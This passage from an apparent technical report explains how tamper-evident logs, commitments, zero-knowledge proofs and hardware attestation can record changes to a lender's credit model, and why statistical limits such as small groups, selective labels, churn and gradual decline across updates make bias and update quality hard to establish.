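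These logs use a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs until only one remains, called the root. A single entry d has the fingerprint H(0 ‖ d), and two neighbouring fingerprints combine as H(1 ‖ left ‖ right). The leading 0 or 1 stops anyone from passing off a combined fingerprint as an entry. In a log of n entries, the number of entries in the left branch is the largest power of two smaller than n, and the right branch holds the rest.

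In a log with seven entries, let [1–4] stand for the fingerprint that covers entries 1 to 4. To prove that entry 4 is in the log, the owner supplies [3], [1–2] and [5–7]. The reviewer computes [4] from the entry itself and combines it with [3] to get [3–4], then with [1–2] to get [1–4], and finally with [5–7] to get the root. If this root matches the published one, the entry is in the log.

A consistency proof shows that the owner has only added entries to the end of the log. Suppose the owner published one root when the log had three entries and another when it had seven. The owner now supplies the fingerprints [1–2], [3], [4] and [5–7]. The auditor combines [1–2] with [3], which must give the old root. She then combines [3] with [4], adds [1–2] on the left and [5–7] on the right, and must get the new root. Because both calculations use the same [1–2] and [3], the first three entries are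 unchanged and in the same order. For a log of n entries, the proof contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 fingerprints. For a million entries that is 21, or 672 bytes with SHA-256.

An owner could still keep two separate trees and show one to the regulator and the other to a court. Each tree would pass its consistency checks. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that users have to trust each log's operator until someone deploys a remedy outside their specification. The regulator and the court would discover the deception if they compared roots. Printing the root in a newspaper therefore protects better than sending it privately to each of them.

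Certificate issuers also have a reason to log every certificate, because browsers can reject one that comes without proof of logging. The lender's transition log lacks this safeguard against omissions, since a loan denial affects the applicant just as much whether or not the model that made it was logged.

### Committing to a rule or a model in advance

Publishing a fingerprint can reveal a short entry. If the lender published the fingerprint of "minimum AUC gain: 0.02", a competitor could try 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and see which one matched. A cryptographic commitment prevents this by mixing in a secret random value. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a sealed envelope. Outsiders cannot read the contents and the owner cannot change them, but the owner can open it later by revealing the contents and an opening key.

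A change is warranted only if the standard existed before the test. The lender could publish a commitment to its standard in January and open it for the reviewer in October, which would prove that it had set the 0.02 threshold by January. It could cheat by publishing separate commitments to thresholds of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 in January and opening only the convenient one. The public record therefore has to show how many commitments the lender made, and the lender has to open all of them. Even then, the lender might have run the test privately before January.

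Kroll and colleagues discuss a similar trick, in which an operator reruns a program that makes random choices until it gives the preferred result. They propose having the program derive all its random choices from one recorded starting number supplied by a public procedure or a trusted third party.

A system's owner can commit to meaningless data or refuse to reveal what it committed to. Everyone then knows that it misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer could assume the worst, but they would rather prevent the problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The owner publishes commitments to the model, the applicant's data and the result, then proves that this model, applied to these data, gives this result.

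For the April refusal, the lender would prove that version 4.0 produced the score. The reviewer could match the model's commitment to the one in the transition log without seeing any parameters, and a court could later order the lender to open all three. If the lender used the same model commitment for every applicant that week, outsiders would also know that it had applied one model to all of them.

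### How a proof checks a large calculation

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how such proofs handle a neural network. The prover first rewrites the network's calculations as exact arithmetic on whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed prime, like the hours on a clock. For functions that are awkward to express this way, the prover shows that every input and output pair it used appears in a table of correct pairs. Most of the remaining work is long sums of products, which the verifier can check without adding them up, using a method called sumcheck.

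As a small example without the wrap-around, let f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy. The prover claims that the four values of f with x and y each equal to 0 or 1 add up to 11.

1. The prover sends the formula 5x + 3, which should be f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and checks that 3 + 8 = 11.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 4. The formula gives 23.
3. The prover sends 7y + 8, which should be f(4, y). The verifier checks that 8 + 15 = 23.
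4. The verifier picks a random y, say 2. The formula gives 22, and so does f(4, 2).

A prover who claimed 12 would need a false formula to pass the first check. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a random x almost certainly leaves the prover with a false value to defend in the next round. The verifier then detects the false value in the last step. Each round removes one variable, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. In a real proof the verifier does not have f, so the prover supplies the final value by opening its commitment to the model at the randomly chosen point.

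The prover still has to go through all the terms, which takes most of the computing resources. Proofs use long, exact numbers, but AI chips are designed for short, approximate ones. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues cite a system that allocated about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total to prove a single training step of a model with 7 billion parameters.

### What proofs cost

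Published estimates of proving time vary enormously, partly because they measure different things. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token, or word fragment, for a model with 7 billion parameters. It also repeats an estimate that the zkLLM system would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. That estimate assumes a separate 803-second proof for each new token. Xia and colleagues point out that the 803 seconds cover a whole text of 2,048 tokens, or about 0.39 seconds per token.

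Newer systems produce a single proof for a whole generated answer. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) did this for two small language models, and spreading the work over several machines raised its speed to 1,855 tokens a minute. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead proves that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The figures below come from different hardware and security settings, so they support only rough comparisons.

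| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| DeepProve, by Gailly and colleagues | A whole answer | 124 million; 270 million | 174 tokens a minute; 86 tokens a minute |
| Attestable | A whole answer | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second |
| VeriLoRA | One training step of a small add-on to a fixed model | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
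| *zkLLMPoT* | A finished model's score, on one text of 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

The figure that the start-up Attestable published in August 2026 is far ahead of the others for its model size. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review of the published numbers by the consultancy noze, says the company has not named its proof system. Outsiders therefore cannot check how hard it would be to make a false proof, although the method is meant to remove the need for trust. The system also handles at most 16,000 tokens at a time.

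Proving a model's whole training history takes much more computation. VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as the training step it proves, so a run of 1,000 steps that takes two to four minutes would need roughly 34 to 69 hours of proving. *zkLLMPoT* looks more useful for the lender's log, because the reviewer mainly needs to know whether the new model did well on the right data. The computation needed for its proof does not grow with the length of training. But the prototype was timed on made-up inputs, and it scores the model by the loss minimised in training, so the lender would need a version that uses AUC.

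The lender's model is also probably far smaller than a language model. noze cites a proof that took 2.2 seconds on one processor core for an image classifier with about 15 million parameters. At that speed, a lender could produce a proof for every refusal, or only for the ones that people dispute. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured first convert the model to whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic, which can change its outputs slightly. The lender would have to score applicants with the converted model, or the proof would be about a slightly different model.

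Some checks need less computation but give a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) puts all the intermediate values of a calculation into a Merkle tree, then opens only those along one path through the network. Building the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. But the check reveals some of the model's weights and can miss tampering elsewhere in the network. Statistical tests of which model a service is running also need little computation, and they too give only probable answers.

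### Attestation and public software logs

Companies already use hardware attestation on a large scale because the chip only has to identify the loaded software, not prove each calculation. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering it. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip. Before sending any data, a user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved versions.

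Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone, combines attestation with a public log. Apple enters the fingerprint of every software release in an append-only log, and the phone encrypts each request so that only servers running a logged release can read it, much as browsers refuse websites whose certificates are not logged. Apple promised to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry, or earlier if a relevant update came out. A release could therefore serve users for up to three months before outsiders could inspect it.

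In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run on Google's servers with NVIDIA chips. Apple added an append-only ledger of the hardware. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestation that depends on at least two independent vendors, so that one vendor's compromised key is not enough to defeat it. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

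Apple's record is incomplete as a transition log. It shows that the software changed, but it was not designed to record what triggered the change, which alternatives were rejected or who approved it. Apple also deletes each request once the server has answered it, so a reviewer could not look up a disputed answer in a decision log. The lender could adopt the fingerprints and the public log, but not the deletion, because it has to keep records of its refusals.

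Meta uses a similar arrangement for AI features in WhatsApp. The phone checks the server's fingerprint against a ledger kept by a third party, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). A review by the security firm NCC Group (2025) covered transparency proofs for the model's prompts as well as for the software, so the scheme includes some changes that don't alter the model's weights.

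Another security firm, Trail of Bits, found 28 problems in Meta's system, eight of them serious. One of the serious ones, described in its *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), was that the attestation did not guarantee freshness. A signed fingerprint shows what a machine was running when the chip signed it. Unless something ties the fingerprint to the present, such as a new random number from the user's phone, an operator could change the software and still present the old signature. In the lender's case, evidence about version 3.2 could pass as evidence about whatever replaced it. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026) reports that Meta dealt with all the problems before launch.

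Attestation can also connect a test to the model in use. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, in *Attestable Audits*, propose running a model's safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, so that users can verify they are dealing with the model that passed. The lender could use this to tie version 4.0's AUC of 0.75 to the fingerprint c07b, and that fingerprint to the April refusal.

All these schemes depend on the chip maker and on the quality of the approved software. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) stresses that attestation cannot rule out flaws or backdoors. noze adds that NVIDIA's guarantees for its H100 chip do not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This matters if the lender keeps the servers in its own building, because the company under review would then have physical access to them.

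### Omissions, false entries and causes

If the lender raised its refusal threshold for a week in May and logged nothing, the hash chain would still be intact and every consistency proof would pass, because these methods protect only the entries that someone makes. A decision log with model tags helps a little, because a fingerprint that appears beside a refusal but not in the transition log shows that the lender left out a version change. Comparing the two logs would still miss the threshold change unless the fingerprint also covered the threshold. It would also miss any models that the lender tested and rejected, since they never scored an applicant.

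A chain also preserves false entries. If the lender's true arrears were 4.8%, not the logged 5.8%, the gap from the prediction was too small to set off an alarm, and the change had no real trigger. The lender could prove that 5.8% follows from the loan records it committed to, but it supplied those records itself. Someone would have to check them against another source, such as the borrowers' bank statements.

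Dates are easier to check. Publishing an entry's fingerprint proves that the entry existed by the time of publication. To prove that it was not written much earlier, the lender can include in the entry a public number that nobody could have predicted, such as one of the random values that a US standards agency publishes every few minutes.

But even when the dates in a log are certain, they don't establish what caused a change, as Ojewale and colleagues concede. Automatic switches can be checked more closely than human decisions, such as a committee's, which nobody can rerun. Anyone with the logged measurements and the version of the switching rule in force at the time can rerun the rule and see whether it produces the logged switch, although the measurements could still be false.

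## Why a transition log alone cannot establish bias

Even if the lender's log is complete, accurate and protected against edits, it describes models, and a claim of bias concerns the people those models approve or refuse. A reviewer investigating such a claim starts with a fairness gap, the difference between two groups in a measure such as approval rate. A gap does not prove bias, since the groups may differ in ways that matter for repayment, but without one the claim has little support. The log lacks most of the data she needs to measure this gap.

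### Averages hide groups

The lender receives 10,000 applications a month, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. Suppose the move from version 3.2 to version 4.0 had this effect:

| | Approved by 3.2 | Approved by 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5,400 (60%) | 5,400 (60%) |
| Group B | 500 (50%) | 450 (45%) |
| Everyone | 5,900 (59%) | 5,850 (58.5%) |

Group B makes up a tenth of applicants, so its five-point fall lowers the overall rate by only half a point. The overall rate typically differs by about 0.7 points between two months by chance alone, so nobody watching it would have reason to look further. If version 4.0 had also approved 50 more people from group A, the overall rate would not have changed.

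The group results in the lender's log would not show the fall either. They are AUCs, which measure only how well a model ranks borrowers, and group B's rose slightly. If version 4.0 rates everyone in group B as somewhat riskier than before, their order and the AUC stay the same, but fewer of them reach the score they need for a loan.

The reviewer needs approval rates for each group under each version of the model. She can calculate them from a log that records each decision and the version that made it, if she also knows each applicant's group.

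### Small groups need time

She then has to rule out chance, because a different 1,000 people from group B would have had a slightly different approval rate under the same model. Statisticians plan such tests by fixing two probabilities. The significance level, usually 5%, is the probability of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Power, often set at 80%, is the probability of detecting a real change of a given size. *Statistical primer*, an introduction to sample-size calculations, gives a formula for the number of people needed under each version:

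n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% statistical power. For a fall from 0.50 to 0.45, the formula gives (1.384 + 0.594)² / 0.0025, or about 1,565 group B applicants under each version.

About 230 people from group B apply each week, so each version has to run for almost seven weeks. Version 4.0 had been live for one week when it refused the applicant who complained. Smaller changes take far longer to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a fall of two points would require about 9,800 people under each version, or nearly ten months.

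If the lender changed versions every week, the reviewer would have 230 group B applicants on each side of a switch, and her test would have about 19% power, so she would miss roughly four out of five such falls. A measured difference would have to be at least about nine points to count as significant, so any fall she did detect would look at least nearly twice its true size. A year of weekly tests would also produce two or three false alarms even if no version change affected group B. She could pool the weeks if the lender kept alternating between the same two versions, but not if it introduced a new version each week.

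The two periods don't have to be equally long. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar formula that allows unequal samples. If the reviewer used a year's 12,000 group B applicants under the old version, she would need only about 830 under the new one, which takes less than four weeks. But she would have to assume that nothing else affecting approvals had changed for a year.

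She can save more time by running both versions on the same applicants. Suppose 7% of group B applicants would be approved by version 3.2 but refused by version 4.0, and 2% would be refused by version 3.2 but approved by version 4.0. The approval rate again falls by five points, but about 280 people are now enough to detect it, because chance differences between two sets of applicants no longer matter. She needs the stored applications and working copies of both models, and she can use the log's fingerprints to check that she has the right copies.

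Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate these limits for tests at the 5% level. If a system refuses half of all applicants, the result for a group of ten is significant only if the system refuses at least nine of them. If it refuses 90% of applicants, even refusing every member of a group is significant only if the group has at least 35 members. Subgroups of people who belong to two disadvantaged groups are often too small to meet these limits. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for checking models that predict patients' risks, divided its test patients into 78 subgroups. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. The paper calculates that none was large enough to test reliably for a five-point gap.

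A test that finds nothing in a small group is weak evidence of fairness. In one set of simulations, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) introduced a 15-point gap and detected it in about 9% of runs when the group had five members, but in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating an undetected gap in a small group as unresolved and looking at other evidence, such as the features the model uses and the organisation's documented practice. The reasons and rejected options recorded in the transition log can help with this.

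### When nobody recorded the groups

Often the lender doesn't know who belongs to group B. US law bars lenders from collecting race or ethnicity from applicants for credit cards, car loans or student loans, as Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) explain in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. Analysts then estimate race or ethnicity from proxies such as surname and address. The US consumer finance regulator used such estimates in an analysis that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

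A census may show how many people in a district belong to group B, and the lender's records show how many applicants there got loans, but neither source shows which members of group B got them. Suppose version 4.0's applicants come from two districts. In a district with n applicants, of whom b are in group B and k are approved, the number of group B approvals is at least b + k − n (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of b and k.

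| District | Applicants | In group B | Approved | Approved from group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 250 to 450 |
| South | 9,000 | 200 | 5,400 | 0 to 200 |
| Both | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5,850 | 250 to 650 |

Group B's approval rate could be anywhere from 25% to 65%, and the gap between the groups could be anywhere from 37 points in favour of group A to 7 points in favour of group B. The true gap grew from 10 points under version 3.2 to 15 under version 4.0, but the reviewer cannot detect a five-point change within a range that wide. Even though district predicts group membership well here, the reviewer cannot tell which group has the higher approval rate.

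She could get a single figure by assuming that both groups have the same approval rate within each district. This gives group B 480 approvals and a gap of about 12 points. If group B does worse within each district, this estimate of the gap is too low. In other data the estimate can be too high, and Kallus and colleagues cite mortgage studies in which using estimated race exaggerated the true gap. They prove that the data alone determine the gap only if the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the decision.

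They also tested their bounds on 14,903 US mortgage applications with self-reported race. Using county, income or both as proxies, the bounds on the gap between each racial group and the rest contained the true value, but they also contained zero. More applications would not have helped much, because sampling error was already small. Better proxies helped in a second test, on a formula for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. Patients' genetic data narrowed the bounds enough to establish that the formula correctly recommended a high dose less often for Asian patients than for others.

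The lender can remedy this by asking applicants which group they belong to, where the law allows it. A survey of a random sample would give a usable estimate, as long as the people who answer resemble those who don't.

### Refused applicants have no repayment record

Even an exact approval-rate gap would not settle whether version 4.0 is unfair to group B. According to the log, the old model underestimated the risk of lending to people with irregular incomes. If such people are more common in group B, some of the 50 extra refusals a month may have been sound. The reviewer would like to know what share of the people who would repay on time each version approves (its true-positive rate).

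Version 4.0 approves 450 people in group B in a month. Suppose 26 of them fall into arrears and 424 pay on time. Nobody knows whether the 550 refused applicants would have paid on time. If all of them would have fallen into arrears, version 4.0 approved every good borrower in the group, and its true-positive rate is 100%. If all of them would have paid on time, the rate is 424 / 974, or 44%. The same calculation for group A, with the same arrears rate, gives a range from 59% to 100%. The ranges overlap, so either group could be the worse treated.

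This is the selective labels problem, which De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe as a kind of selection bias in which past decisions hide the true outcomes of some cases. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, makes the general point that the data for judging a decision system come from that same system. The problem does not affect approval rates because, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, they don't depend on outcomes. It does affect the AUCs in the lender's log, which the lender calculated from 4,000 past loans and which therefore cover only people it had approved.

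*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions under which analysts can recover a single answer. The first is that, among people with the same recorded data, approval is unrelated to whether they would repay. A loan officer who acts on an impression from an interview would violate this assumption. The second is that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval and some chance of refusal. A strict score threshold violates it, because the lender never sees whether anyone below the threshold would have repaid. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore warn that standard corrections for selection bias often fail even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew.

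The lender could remove this limit by lending to a small random share of the people it would normally refuse and recording whether they repay, though it would lose money on some of these loans. Changing versions also provides part of the missing data at no cost. The reviewer can run version 4.0 on the people version 3.2 approved, find those it would have refused, and count how many of them paid on time. She cannot do the same for people version 3.2 refused, because they have no repayment record with the lender.

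Outcomes take months to arrive, and tests that use them require larger samples. In an example based on US income data, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many people to test for a gap in true-positive rates as for a gap in approval rates.

### Decisions can flip while the totals stand still

Now suppose that version 4.0 changes individual decisions but leaves every approval rate unchanged. Each month it refuses 400 people whom version 3.2 would have approved and approves 400 whom version 3.2 would have refused. If group B accounts for 40 people in each set, its approval rate stays at 50% and group A's stays at 60%.

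Predictive churn is the share of cases on which an old and a new model disagree, which is 8% in this example. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) shows that accuracy reveals little about churn. If one model is right 90% of the time and its successor 91%, they may disagree on only 1% of cases, if the successor corrected some errors and made no new ones, or on 10% + 9% = 19%, if the two make entirely different mistakes. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) likewise concludes that churn cannot be inferred from accuracy on test data and has to be measured separately.

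Watson-Daniels and colleagues measured it by training standard neural networks on part of a dataset and then retraining them on all of it:

| Data | Predictions that flipped after training on twice as much data | Predictions that flipped after adding the last 5% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| Credit | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| Mortgage applications | 4.2% | 0.7% |

The AUC was 0.89 in every case. At the rates for credit, between 290 and 500 of the lender's 10,000 monthly decisions would flip. The example's 8% is higher than any of these rates, but a second kind of network, designed to estimate its own uncertainty, flipped between 6.7% and 12% of predictions after the larger update.

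Decisions can also flip with no new data, because many models may fit the same data almost equally well, which is called predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) illustrates this with 100 people in four blocks of 25. Each of four models gets a different block wrong. All four are 75% accurate, but any two disagree about 50 people, and every person's prediction depends on which model is chosen.

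Real data can come close to this. Marx and colleagues studied eight datasets on US defendants and prisoners, with models that predicted outcomes such as rearrest. In one dataset, switching to a model with an error rate one percentage point higher could change 17% of predictions, and 44% of people received conflicting predictions from models within that margin. Across the eight datasets, the share of people with conflicting predictions ranged from 4% to 53%. In a dataset on violent crime, the share was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

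These are worst cases, which the researchers found by searching for the models that disagreed most. When they varied ordinary training settings instead, the figures fell from 17% and 44% to 7% and 10%. The best models on these datasets were also wrong about a third of the time, which leaves more room for disagreement than there would be between more accurate models. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that even when there are many good models, their predictions may overlap so much that the problem is far milder than worst-case figures suggest. For the lender, the churn figures are probably the better guide, since they come from ordinary retraining and include data on credit.

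A flip may also correct a wrong prediction, which *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) describes as desirable. Other flips are arbitrary. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that some patients' predicted diagnoses depended on the random number used to start training. If a person makes the final decision, some flipped scores may not change it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) finds little earlier evidence on this, and describes an experiment in college admissions that randomly assigns which of two equally accurate models' scores a reviewer sees.

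Before the change, the lender could measure churn by running both versions on the same month's applications and logging how many people in each group would gain or lose approval. That takes four numbers for two groups. The lender would still need the missing repayment records to find out which of the changed decisions were mistakes.

### Comparing before with after

A record of changes does not show a bias that exists both before and after a transition. If version 3.2 had an unjustified ten-point gap and version 4.0 kept it, the log would show an orderly replacement. The lender's test standard would not detect the gap either, because the standard only limits how much worse version 4.0 may be than version 3.2. A gap can also widen while the model stays the same, as patients or borrowers change. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh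 and Matheny (2022) use the term "fairness drift" for a model's performance changing more for some groups than for others.

The log gives the date of the change, so the reviewer can compare group B's approval rate before and after 14 April instead of searching years of figures for a break. If the rate drops, she has a reason to suspect the new version, but several other things must be true before she can blame it.

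The people assessed before and after the change must be comparable. Davis and colleagues give an example from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where a model flags patients at risk of suicidal behaviour. In the model's first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021, the figure rose to 136. The hospital had begun using the model on a much broader range of patients, and the model itself had not deteriorated. Among the original kind of patient, the figure was still 22. A reviewer who saw only the monthly totals could have blamed the model for a rise caused by the change in patients.

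Everything else that affects approvals must stay the same during the change, including the refusal threshold, the lender's advertising and the instructions to staff who check borderline cases. The lender must also have moved everyone to version 4.0 at once, or tagged each decision with the version that made it. If the comparison uses repayment, it must follow both groups of borrowers for the same length of time.

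The trigger for a change can distort a before-and-after comparison. Lenders replace models when results look bad, and bad results are partly due to chance. If arrears had reached 5.8% partly by chance, they would probably have fallen somewhat under version 3.2 as well, but the comparison would attribute the improvement to version 4.0.

Comparing group B with group A can help check for some of these problems. If group A's approval rate stayed at 60% while group B's fell by five points, a general tightening of credit is an unlikely explanation. But this comparison works only if the two rates would otherwise have moved together. The reviewer can partly test that by looking at how they moved in earlier months.

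Running both versions on the same applicants removes differences between the people before and after, but an audit can still be inconclusive or wrong. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) simulated audits that compared an updated model with its unchanged original on the same cases, over ten periods of 1,250 cases each. Each audit tested whether the gap between two groups' observable true-positive rates had changed by more than half a percentage point. With a common method for calculating the margin of error, 1,919 of 2,000 audits reached no conclusion, 78 were right and 3 were wrong. Another method, which gave margins of the same width but placed them differently, produced 376 right conclusions and 43 wrong ones from the same data. Of the wrong ones, 13 reported a meaningful reduction in the gap that had not happened.

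Chance is part of the difficulty because it makes small gaps look larger. Suppose the old model approves exactly half of the good borrowers in both groups. The two rates will almost never be equal in a sample, so the measured size of the gap is nearly always above zero. It averages about two points with 500 good borrowers from one group and 2,000 from the other. If the new model's true gap is five points, chance adds almost nothing to it, because the sample gap rarely changes direction. The measured increase therefore averages about three points instead of five. Ceross and Zhu show that averaging over more periods of the same size doesn't correct the error and only makes the wrong figure look more precise.

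They also recommend reporting each group's own rate, because a gap can shrink when the better-off group does worse. In their example with US census data on employment, the gap between Black and white people's false-positive rates fell by an average of 0.69 points under one weighting of the records, even though the rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points. When the researchers weighted the same records to represent numbers of people, the gap grew by 0.53 points.

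In such audits, the transition log supplies the date and can also help show that two model versions are identical. Two models may agree on every sampled case and still differ elsewhere, so Ceross and Zhu require evidence from model records before treating two versions as identical. Matching fingerprints in the log would provide that evidence.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, try to avoid a new audit after every transition. The owner gives the auditor a sample of the current model's decisions and the set of models it might adopt next. The auditor then looks for the models in that set that would leave the approval-rate gap unchanged. Ajarra and Basu prove that an auditor can identify all of these, within a chosen margin of error, for any finite set of models, but not for sets of unlimited flexibility. The lender could then switch to any model on the auditor's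 list without changing the gap by more than that margin, if its applicants stayed the same. The new model could still refuse hundreds of people whom the old one would have approved.

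## Simulations of rules for approving model updates

A change counts as warranted only if the replacement was better by a standard set beforehand. A reviewer can check this for the lender's move from version 3.2 to version 4.0. But even if every change in a series meets a reasonable standard, the system can end up worse than it started. Statisticians have studied this problem with simulations, because in a simulation they know the true quality of every model and can count an approval rule's mistakes.

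The main framework comes from *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019). The FDA's discussion paper of the same year had not specified how makers should check their planned changes. Feng, Emerson and Simon treated each approval as a hypothesis test and studied what happens when a company runs such tests repeatedly.

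### Acceptable updates

Suppose a company judges its models on several measures, and a higher score is better on each. Let mₖ(f) be the true score of model f on measure k. The company also sets a non-inferiority margin εₖ, the largest loss it will tolerate on that measure. Replacing model f with model g is acceptable if

mₖ(g) ≥ mₖ(f) − εₖ for every measure k, and mₖ(g) > mₖ(f) for at least one.

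The new model must be non-inferior on every measure and superior on at least one. The idea comes from drug trials, where a new drug is allowed to be slightly less effective than the old one if it has some other advantage.

Nobody knows the true scores, so the company estimates them from test data. It assumes the update is unacceptable and approves it only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. With a test at the 5% significance level, an unacceptable update passes at most 5% of the time.

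### How a series of small losses passes

One of the paper's examples of a real device is ContaCT, which looks for blocked large arteries in brain scans. It detected 87% of blockages (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 89% of patients without one (its specificity). In a hypothetical case, its maker sets a margin of one percentage point and proposes ten updates, each of which loses 0.8 points of sensitivity and gains 0.3 points of specificity.

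| Update | Sensitivity | Specificity | Loss of sensitivity against the current model | Loss of sensitivity against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 89.0% | | |
| 1 | 86.2% | 89.3% | 0.8, passes | 0.8, passes |
| 2 | 85.4% | 89.6% | 0.8, passes | 1.6, fails |
| 5 | 83.0% | 90.5% | 0.8, passes | 4.0, fails |
| 10 | 79.0% | 92.0% | 0.8, passes | 8.0, fails |

If the maker compares each update with the current model, all ten pass. The software then misses 210 out of 1,000 patients with a blockage, up from 130. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can happen without any improvement to the model, because raising the score at which the software sounds an alarm also lowers sensitivity and raises specificity.

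The example treats the true scores as known. With real data, the maker would have to show that a true loss of 0.8 points is within the one-point margin. If the two models disagree on 4% of patients with a blockage, the maker would need about 62,000 such patients for an 80% chance of passing the sensitivity test. Few companies have that many, so a proper test would usually stop these updates. A cruder rule that only checks whether the measured loss is below the margin would pass each update on sensitivity more than half the time. A wide margin also makes it easier for a worse model to pass. With a five-point margin and a true loss of 2.5 points, about 400 patients with a blockage would give the same 80% chance.

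Comparing every update with the original model stops the decline at the second update, but it can also let a new version lose nearly all the improvement from earlier updates. Suppose that earlier updates had raised both sensitivity and specificity to 93%. A new version with a sensitivity of 86.5% and a specificity of 89.5% would still pass, because it is within one percentage point of the original on one measure and better on the other.

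China's medical regulator uses a fixed baseline of this kind. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, retraining a device on new data normally counts as a major change, which needs a new review, if performance differs significantly from the last registered version. Minor changes do not move the baseline, so they cannot add up unnoticed as the ten updates do. But a small test can miss a real difference. With separate samples of 200 diseased patients for each version, a fall in sensitivity from 87% to 80% would just miss statistical significance. Under a non-inferiority rule, such a small sample would instead make the update harder to approve.

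### Policies with an error budget

Feng, Emerson and Simon designed two policies that compare each candidate with every model approved so far. They call an approval bad if the new model is unacceptable relative to any earlier approved model, so gradual decline and a fall back to the starting point both count.

The first policy, BAC, limits the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 in 15 time steps. If the company proposes one update per step and divides the limit evenly, each update is allowed an error rate of a little over 1%, instead of the usual 5%. The policy compares the candidate with the approved models from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. To be approved, an unacceptable candidate must pass the first comparison it ought to fail, so each comparison can use the update's full error rate. When a test drops out of the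 window, its share of the limit becomes available again.

BABR, the other policy, gives a company a larger budget when it improves its model. It limits the expected number of bad approvals divided by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks. A benchmark is an approved model that has beaten the previous benchmark without the help of a margin. If the ratio used all approvals instead of only benchmarks, a company could inflate the count by switching back and forth between two models that are each within the other's margin.

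### What the simulations found

The researchers ran each simulation 50 times, with a margin of five points for both sensitivity and specificity. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated. Two approvals in a row therefore left the model 1.25 points worse on both. In another, the proposed models improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement.

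The table gives averages over the 50 runs. Bad approvals are the average number in the worst 15-step window.

| Rule | Decline: updates approved | Decline: bad approvals | Decline: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: updates approved | Ups and downs: bad approvals | Ups and downs: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 0 | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 0 | 69.7% |
| Compare with the current model | 8.9 | 1.18 | 71.5% | 2.7 | 0.02 | 80.1% |
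| Compare with the original | 1.2 | 0.06 | 77.9% | 42.4 | 6.30 | 74.9% |
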